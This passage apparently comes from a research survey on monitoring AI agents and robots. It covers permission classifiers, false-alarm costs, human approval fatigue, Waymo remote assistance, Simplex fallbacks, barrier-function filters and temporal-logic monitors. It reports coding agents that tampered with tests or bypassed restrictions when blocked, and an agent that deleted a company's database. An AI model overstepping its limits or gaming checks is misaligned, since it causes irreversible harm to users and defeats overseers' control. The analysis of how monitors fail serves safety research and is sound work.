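Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a system where some of the jobs belonged to other people. Of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, 115 (81%) went ahead. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't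 contradict Anthropic's, because they chose requests at the boundary of what the user had allowed. An error rate measured on one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Making a false alarm cheaper

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, a coding agent that makes 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false block. This is tolerable because the agent can expect only 0.8 false blocks on average, and after each one it usually has to retry only one call. But if every false block sent the agent back to the start, it would need about 307 calls and 1.2 restarts on average to finish the same work.

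The same false-alarm rate, 0.4% per check, would be too high for the simulated arm. A typical successful run by OpenVLA-OFT lasts 97 steps, so a monitor that checked it every 8 steps would make about 12 checks and wrongly stop about 4.7% of successful runs. If every alarm led to a reset, the monitor would do more harm than good even if it caught every failure.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the intervention, and not directly on whether the agent has a body. A robot that can pause safely and continue may lose only seconds, whereas one that falls when it loses power may need much more than a reset. False blocks can also seriously disrupt a coding agent's work if they come in a row. The agent may try several versions of a harmless command that the classifier keeps misjudging, and after three consecutive blocks the program stops the agent if no developer is present.

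Designers can also gather better evidence before they block anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network disabled, and shows a language model what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

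Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with harmful code hidden inside, and on harmless versions of the same 102 tasks. With Anthropic's classifier, run with an OpenAI model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and 3.9% of the harmless ones were blocked. With Caper, those figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. When the model behind Caper had to judge from the conversation alone, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Better evidence reduced both kinds of error in this test, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

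Each block by Caper adds about 1.5 seconds of sandbox time. The results may be weaker outside the laboratory, because Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the tasks, and none of the hidden code tried to detect the sandbox. Robots can't use exactly the same method, because a robot can't make a movement, check the result and then undo it.

### What the price of an intervention implies for the threshold

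Let K be the cost of intervening when the alarm is false, and B the net benefit when it is genuine. If P is the probability that the alarm is genuine, intervening pays on average when P × B > (1 − P) × K, or:

P > K / (K + B)

For the monitor in the worked example, K is 1.24 resets and B is 0.09, so its operator should reset the arm only when at least 93% sure that the run will fail. Only about 121 of its 184 alarms, or 66%, were genuine.

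Suppose that, for a coding agent, a false block wastes one minute and a correct one saves ten hours of repairs. Blocking then saves time on average whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 601, or about 0.17%. If one call in a thousand is harmful, only about one in six of the classifier's alarms is genuine, as calculated earlier, but acting on them would still be worthwhile. Acting on the robot monitor's alarms would not be, even though they are much more reliable.

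The same reasoning applies to whether Anthropic's slow stage is worth having. Out of 100,000 calls with 100 harmful ones, the fast stage alone would catch about 10 more harmful calls than both stages together, but it would also block about 8,100 more harmless ones. That is about 780 extra false blocks for each extra harmful call caught. If each false block wasted a minute, they would waste 13 hours in total, so removing the slow stage would be worthwhile only if the average harmful call did more harm than losing 13 hours. Without the slow stage, a session would also reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls, and a person would then have to take over. Anthropic could reasonably use the slow stage for ordinary coding and skip it for commands that might destroy a company's only copy of its data.

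Nobody seems to have measured K and B for robots and software agents in the same units. *RESCUE* assumes its values rather than measuring them, and its simulated failures do no damage. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of intervening, but they did so in a text game and studied failed tasks rather than harmful actions. Anthropic counts the classifier's errors but doesn't report how much time a false block wastes or how much damage a correct one prevents. Evaluations of VLA probes usually measure only how well and how early the probes predict failure.

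To fill this gap, researchers could save the state before each alarm, continue with and without the intervention, and record the time, money and damage each time. For software agents, they could do this in a sandbox. For robots, they could count failures and recoveries in a simulator, but they would need real machines to measure the losses from a reset, a broken object or a fall. They could start with a robot that gets its plans from a language model, because it would let them compare the losses from a blocked tool call with those from an interrupted movement on the same task.

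## What human overseers add, and where they fail

One response to an alarm is to hand the decision to a person, which helps only if the person decides better than the machine would. People can fail because they don't have time to respond before harm occurs, don't look closely even when they have time, can't see important information on the screen, or have too many agents needing them at once. All four failures appear in systems the public already uses.

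### Remote assistants for driverless cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the assistants answer the cars' requests rather than watch the cars, and a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who answers it and then waits for a request from another car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean.

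About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo lets tired assistants log out at any time and passes their tasks to others. It decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake until they retrain.

In this arrangement, remote assistants can help only when the car detects that it is uncertain. If the car misjudges a situation with high confidence, as the Cruise car did with its crash, it won't request help, and the assistants can't correct the error.

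Waymo says its assistants advise and don't drive. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that someone who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He suggests that a car waiting for such an answer may briefly drop to Level 2, the level of automation that requires constant human supervision. The label could affect who needs a license and who is liable. Koopman thinks the safety question, though, is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

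### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

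A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The car had behaved correctly until a person gave it bad advice. Waymo's main safeguard against such advice is that the car can reject it. This should work when an assistant suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It works less well when the car requests help with a fact its software can't determine confidently, because it then has little basis for rejecting the answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about dangerous advice, and on this point the criticism seems fair.

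The Austin case doesn't support the same office's argument that overseas assistants add risk because their connections are slower. The assistant was at a US center, where Waymo's typical delay is shorter, and the car was standing still. NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, so the cause might have been a poor image or carelessness. The investigation is still open, as is the federal recall query into Waymo's school-bus incidents.

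One remedy would be to ask a second assistant whenever a wrong answer could put someone in danger. If each assistant wrongly answered "No" for 1 in 200 stopped buses, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for 1 in 40,000. The benefit would be smaller if both misread the same unclear image. The extra wait would do little harm here, because a car that has stopped for a school bus is supposed to stay stopped anyway.

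### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

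Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to move it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

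A standard result from queueing theory shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose N cars share m assistants, each answer takes an assistant S seconds, and a car drives for Z seconds between receiving one answer and needing the next. Once every assistant is busy, the average time from a request to its answer is:

R = (N × S / m) − Z

With 800 cars, 70 assistants and 30 seconds per answer, the first term is 343 seconds. If each car needs help only every ten minutes, the assistants can keep up. If each car reaches another confusing intersection after one minute, the average wait is 283 seconds, or nearly five minutes. With twice as many cars and no extra assistants, the wait would be more than ten minutes. The 30 seconds and the one minute are invented, and the real assistants also served other cities.

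In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of a power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agencies acknowledge that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

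Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He and Waymo both blame the number of requests, but they differ on how well Waymo should have prepared. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and agreed that cities rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

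A minimal risk condition can include stopping in a lane. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the definition needs a minimum standard. Stopping makes a car less likely to hit anyone, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. Zoox says it watches how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. In the formula, fewer questions mean a larger Z, and taking cars out of service reduces N.

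Extra staff may not help if the cars stop working. In March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

### Developers who approve commands

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands gets many more questions than a remote assistant gets from any one car, because the agent asks about routine commands too. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review these commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

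The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so they were no better on the cases where help was most needed.

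People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall. Part of the drop in people's rate might be because hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The comparison has limits. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary developers because they had no project of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers blocked. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier did much worse when Ji and colleagues tested it on vague requests. Still, even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

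Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. If only one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The approval rate doesn't measure whether users reject the right prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than they read commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure measures engagement more than safety.

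Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. If it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, the rates of detected harm across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and the classifier would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, which would be needed to rule this out.

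### Too many prompts and too little in them

Some developers respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent began with permission checks bypassed, according to the company's August figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

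The two problems need different remedies, because a longer explanation won't help a developer who has stopped reading, and careful reading won't reveal the contents of a file that the prompt doesn't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that developers have to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. They need information about the computer to judge what the operation will do, but they already know what they wanted, which is the most important information for judging whether it fits.

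Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Richer displays, such as a preview of file changes or an outline of a plan, usually accompany other kinds of approval.

Reviewers can be more effective when they are asked to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that asks a person to review five actions with one that asks about hundreds. With the second monitor, the person is used to clicking "Approve" by the time the harmful request arrives. Anthropic's results allow a rough calculation. Suppose the selective monitor passes on only 60% of harmful actions, and an alert reviewer blocks 17% of those. About 10% of harmful actions are then stopped. If the other monitor passes on every harmful action, but its reviewer blocks only 5%, half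 as many are stopped. Both results are poor, which is a reason not to make a person the only barrier.

### Taking over a moving machine

A coding agent's command can wait for a person's answer, but a driver may have to take control of a car that is already in trouble. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 13 m/s, a car travels 35 meters in 2.72 seconds and 257 meters in 19.79 seconds.

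An average is a poor basis for design because some drivers take far longer than most. Liang and colleagues therefore propose to calculate the warning for each situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to finish the maneuver after the first response. In the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with an average buffer of 6 seconds. A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

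A quick response also doesn't guarantee a good one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites experiments in which drivers who understood the scene better did not always take over faster or more safely, and mental load seemed to matter more.

Much of this research uses driving simulators, but Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied real drives in partially automated cars, which the driver must supervise throughout. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged. People who are already watching can therefore step in without a request.

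The danger often kept growing after drivers took over from the driving system. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. This doesn't show that the handover caused the danger, because nobody knows what the system would have done if the driver had left it on. But a safety system that switches off as soon as a driver touches the brake may be shutting off too early.

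Comparable figures for people supervising robot arms are harder to find. In one setting of *RESCUE*, the median horizon for letting the arm carry on was step 44, or 2.2 seconds into the run at 20 steps a second. A person who needed the average driver's 2.72 seconds would miss that deadline even if an alarm sounded at the start. A skilled operator might still rescue some runs by steering the arm in ways that *RESCUE* didn't test.

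### Where to place a person

Overseers of both physical and software agents can be short of attention, information and capacity. They are short of time mainly with physical agents, but also with software agents once a command is running, as when PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds.

| What the person lacks | Physical agent | Software agent | Where a person can help |
|---|---|---|---|
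| Time | A driver has seconds to brake | A deletion finishes before anyone can react | Setting limits beforehand, or deciding what to do once the agent is in a safe state |
| Attention | A driver gets bored watching a car that rarely errs | A developer clicks through the fiftieth prompt | At a few decisions with serious consequences |
| Information | An assistant judges a street from images | A prompt shows a command but not its effects | Where they can inspect the scene or the result, and can answer "I don't know" |
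| Capacity | Hundreds of cars stop at dark signals | Many agents wait for one developer | Behind a default that stays safe if nobody answers |

A safe default is usually easier to provide for software, because a blocked command can wait, whereas a driverless car waiting for an answer still takes up part of the street. Its operator therefore needs either enough staff for the worst hour or fewer cars on the road. At the February ratio, the 20,000 cars Waymo plans would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car as its software improves, but an average rate of requests is little help in predicting what happens in a blackout or an earthquake.

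Reviewing plans makes better use of a developer's attention than approving every command, but a plan can't show every later step, such as the PocketOS agent's decision to delete a storage volume. Each command therefore still needs an automatic check. People can also interrupt when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. The data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

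People seem to add most when they have information the machine can't get. Most of the classifier misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had approved, which the user knows. When an agent is about to delete old branches, the program could ask, "Did you mean the copies on the shared server too?" instead of showing the command and an "Approve" button. The developer could answer from memory, whereas the assistant in Michigan had to judge a street in Texas.

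## Which robot-monitoring methods work on language-model agents

If people can review only a small share of what an agent does, automatic monitors have to check the rest. Robotics has several established monitor designs, and researchers have tried most of them on language-model agents. Each design depends on assumptions about the machine it monitors, so it works on language-model agents only to the extent that those assumptions still hold.

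### Runtime assurance needs a fallback

The Simplex architecture is the best-known form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one at a safety limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between controllers.

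Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a much simpler program can only brake. Before each movement, a monitor checks whether the braking program could still stop the robot in time after that movement. If it couldn't, the braking program takes over before the robot moves.

A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the robot safe from there. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, and the network's movements go ahead only when the next state is certain to be recoverable, the trusted controller can always take over in time to keep the robot safe. This holds however badly the network behaves, and nobody has to understand the network. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is the case for most companies that rent a language model. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes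 another, Distributed Simplex, in which each agent in a group runs its own check.

The design assumes that staying safe is much easier than doing the task. This is usually true of driving, because a program that can only brake is far simpler than one that can drive. It is less clear what the simple, trusted fallback of a coding agent would be:

| Fallback for a coding agent | When it works | When it fails |
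|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | Nothing gets worse while the agent waits | The agent is halfway through a database migration |
| Restore a snapshot | All the effects are on the operator's own systems | The agent has already sent an email |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available and the work can wait | An attack is spreading |

A simple program can refuse a call. But to finish or reverse a half-done migration safely, a program would need to know what the migration was for, which might require it to be about as capable as the agent.

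*Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan in advance and combines two simple fallbacks. It blocks any tool call that the plan doesn't allow at the current stage. In one example, the language model tried to skip a required check, then corrected itself after Soteria blocked the call and returned a list of the available actions. If a call runs but its result breaks a condition in the plan, Soteria aborts the task, which is safe only if the unfinished work does no harm.

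Refusing an action can also lead an agent to look for a way around the refusal. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in which a lasting obstacle ruled out every legitimate fix. Some tried to bypass the restrictions or tamper with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0% of these runs, and the three models with the next-highest rates did so in 3% to 4%. Every attempt came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked. When the agents also had a tool for handing the task over, only 29 runs contained such an attempt, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

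A hand-off tool is therefore a promising fallback, but the untrusted agent decides when to use it, whereas in Simplex the monitor triggers the hand-off. The agent also decides when to quit. One set of instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tells an agent to quit if it can't be sure that any available action is safe, but to continue if it has a safe action or can safely find out more. An agent that misjudges the danger of its actions would probably also misjudge when to quit.

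The separation between an untrusted agent and a trusted check transfers to language-model agents, but the guarantee does not. *ADMITBench*, which evaluates language models' advice to industrial plants, acknowledges this about its own design. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that must approve an agent's changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate reliably enforces the approval procedure, but the judgment of whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods built for hardware failures to failures of reasoning as an open question.

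### Safety filters and the braking distance

A safety filter corrects individual actions instead of switching controllers. Consider a car traveling at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by a. It needs v²/2a to stop, so its spare distance is:

h = d − v²/2a

The safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero. A filter that waited for h to reach zero would have to brake at full force at the last moment. Engineers therefore often use a control barrier function, which limits how fast h may shrink:

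dh/dt ≥ −αh

The less spare distance is left, the more slowly the car may use it up. If u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

For a car at 13 m/s with brakes that can manage 6 m/s², and with α set to 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
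| 40 m | 25.9 m | Accelerating at up to 6.0 m/s² |
| 27.1 m | 13.0 m | Holding the same speed |
| 20 m | 5.9 m | Braking at 3.3 m/s² or harder |
| 14.1 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 6 m/s² |

If the planner's command is within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest allowed command. The guarantee depends on accurate measurements and a correct value of a. On an icy road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 28 meters to stop, so braking at 27.1 meters is too late.

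Text has no distance or speed, so researchers need substitutes. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes each word or part of a word. They train a small network to give hidden states from harmless answers a positive value and those from harmful answers a negative one. When the value falls too low, the filter shifts the hidden state just enough to satisfy the barrier condition. Across four model families and ten types of attack, this method substantially reduced harmful answers while largely preserving the models' scores on knowledge and math tests.

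Tran and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if the learned boundary captures the intended meaning of safety. Their training data also makes the boundary imprecise, because it labels every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including harmless opening words. Unlike the boundary in the braking example, which comes from physics, this one comes from a classifier that can be wrong.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a toxicity score a set margin below a limit. The filter needs a smooth score, so it may have to use an approximation of the real one, and the margin allows for the approximation's error. If the margin is 0.10 and the two scores never differ by more than 0.03, the real score stays at least 0.07 below the limit. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the score and an idealized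 model, not to a deployed system. The idealized model leaves out how a deployed language model samples its words.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define safety by outcomes instead of words. In one test, an agent has to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. The margin ℓ is the budget minus the cart total. The value of a state z is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

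V(z) = max over policies (min over time ℓ)

A state is safe if V is at least zero. Suppose an agent can remove five items from a $120 cart, and the five most expensive cost $25, $20, $12, $10 and $8. Removing all five brings the cart to $45, which is within budget. If the agent first removes a $2 item, the best four remaining removals bring the cart only to $51, which is over budget. Failure is then certain even with four removals left, just as a car can be certain to crash before it touches anything. For this test, the margin should count only at checkout, since the cart starts over budget.

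Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate this value and suggest a safe action when the agent's own action would lead to failure. The trained model got seven of eight shopping carts under budget, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also got seven without the training, so the shopping test is weak evidence that the filter helps.

The driving test is stronger. The filter controlled a simulated car using only a written description of the scene and reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The best of five general-purpose models did so in 39.5%, and a filter with direct access to the car's position did so in 85.2%. But the text-based filter recognized only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover.

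The experiment also shows why refusing isn't enough. A monitor that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation before a crash, but it didn't increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding a fallback barely helped, because this monitor checked only one action ahead and detected danger too late.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed definition of harm and a simulator that reliably reports outcomes. Filters therefore seem most useful for software agents when a program can measure harm as a number, such as the amount of money spent or the number of files deleted. A filter has no comparable number to check when the rule is to avoid embarrassing the company.

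### Rules about what must happen when

Many of the formal rules in runtime verification use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use this rule for a driverless car:

G((yellow light ∧ stop line ahead) → F[0,100] stopped)

G means "always" and F[0,100] means "at some point in the next 100 steps". Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so whenever the car approaches a stop line at a yellow light, it has ten seconds to stop. The monitor starts a countdown when the condition becomes true, cancels it if the car stops, and reports a violation if the countdown runs out.

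A similar rule could apply to an email agent, for every message m to someone outside the company:

¬send(m) W approve(m)

W means "unless and until", so the agent must not send a message until someone approves it. The logic is as exact as the car's, but "approve" is harder to define than "stopped". Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that a model's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. The monitor needs a trustworthy record that someone approved that specific message.

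Ferrando sets out four conditions under which blocking prevents every effect that breaks a rule:

- Every effect has to pass through a checkpoint.
- The checkpoint has to handle actions in sequence, so that it knows what has already happened.
- The monitor has to reject every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, has to stop the action.

In the PocketOS case, a monitor on the coding agent's file tools would not have met the first condition, because the agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway.

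Language-model agents also tend to try again after a refusal, so a rule has to distinguish what the agent attempts from what actually happens. If a rule forbids the agent from ever *requesting* an unapproved action, one such request breaks the rule permanently, and a monitor that blocks on every violation will reject everything afterward. Ferrando suggests that the monitor instead judge the current request based on what has actually happened, and that a separate log keep the rejected attempt.

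*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a simple format for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, the program can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop, take a preset action or have the model reconsider.

They tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. In 422 cases, the agent prepared a program to run, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, the programs didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the reported figure of over 90%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. The checks took milliseconds.

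The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more often. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. In driving, rules from earlier research prevented violations in all eight scenarios, and o1's rules prevented them in five.

Such rules may also act too late, because they respond only to a forbidden action. ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts leads to another in recorded runs. In one example, a robot in a kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes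 if that probability falls below a threshold.

In seven simulated driving scenarios, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. A car at 13 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 2.2 seconds to stop, so only four of the seven warnings would have given it enough time. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but set off an alarm on every safe drive. Each check took about 100 ms, and a car at 13 m/s travels 1.3 meters in that time.

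Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on driving software and on household robots that a language model plans for, but not on agents that act only through digital tools. A coding agent would be harder to describe because it would need more yes-or-no facts, and each added fact doubles the number of possible combinations, from 32 with five facts to more than a million with 20. The method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the facts it tracks. If those facts don't include whether the agent has read a password, ProbGuard treats the agent the same before and after it reads one.

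Even the tests on robots used less data than a formal guarantee requires. The researchers recorded 30 runs per scenario, but they calculated that a guarantee would require 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for household tasks.

### What an alarm threshold can promise

Conformal prediction uses past runs to decide how high a robot monitor's failure score must be to set off an alarm. Engineers collect n successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. If they want false alarms in at most a share ε of successful runs, they set the threshold at the peak in position:

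k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th peak. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five are above the threshold. With fewer than 19 past runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no threshold can provide the guarantee.

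The guarantee holds regardless of how the network computes the scores, which makes the method attractive for opaque models. But the guarantee limits only false alarms. If the scores were unrelated to failure, the monitor would still keep false alarms below 5% but miss about 95% of failures.

Ma and colleagues use a version whose threshold changes during the run, because a robot's scores naturally vary as it works. They calibrate it on successful runs of tasks included in the robot monitor's training. The guarantee can fail on unfamiliar tasks, where conditions differ from those of the calibration runs, and it often did in tests by Podolinsky and colleagues.

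A language-model agent gets new kinds of requests all the time. Ferrando suggests in his earlier paper on runtime verification that conformal methods designed for changing data could help. Even on familiar work, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across sessions. If 90% of sessions are routine and never set off a false alarm, and the other 10% involve databases and set one off half the time, the overall rate is 5%, but database engineers would still find the monitor unusable.

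The agent can also change the conditions by reacting to the monitor. It may try a different command after one is blocked, so later commands depend partly on earlier alarms. Engineers could recalibrate with the monitor switched on and repeat this after each update to the model. They can collect software runs quickly, but they would have to be sure that the runs they count as successful were harmless.

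### Permitted roads and permitted tools

A driverless car may drive only under certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These can include particular streets, speeds and types of weather. Waymo narrowed such limits when it restricted freeway driving during a software fix. A software agent's permissions play a similar role:

| | Car's operating conditions | Software agent's permissions |
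|---|---|---|
| What they limit | Where and when the car drives | Which tools and data the agent can use |
| What applies the limit | The driving system, which has to notice that conditions have changed | A server or operating system, which checks each request |
| How the limit can fail | Fog arrives during a trip | Someone grants more access than the task needs |
| What harm remains possible | A crash on a permitted road | Harmful use of a permitted tool |

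Permissions are easier to enforce, because a server can reject a request without assessing physical conditions such as the weather. Nowaczyk's permissions let his agent for vehicle power systems read measurements and run simulations, but allow it to change a vehicle only through reversible commands with capped settings. Qin and colleagues vary a robot's permissions with its surroundings, so a movement allowed in simulation may need approval near people.

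The harm that remains is harder to limit for a software agent. *Agentao* (2026) lists the "confused deputy" among the threats to tool-using agents, in which an agent uses a legitimate capability for someone or something it shouldn't. For example, an agent that is allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one. Just as a car can restrict automated driving in bad weather, the program running an agent could withdraw the agent's permission to make payments for the rest of the session after it reads text from strangers.

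### Assumptions that don't carry over

The first assumption is that a monitor can measure the state that matters. Files and databases are easier to read than the physical world, as Wang and colleagues argue in their work on Thea. But whether a software agent has done harm often depends on facts that no file contains, such as what the user meant or whether a stranger has copied a leaked document.

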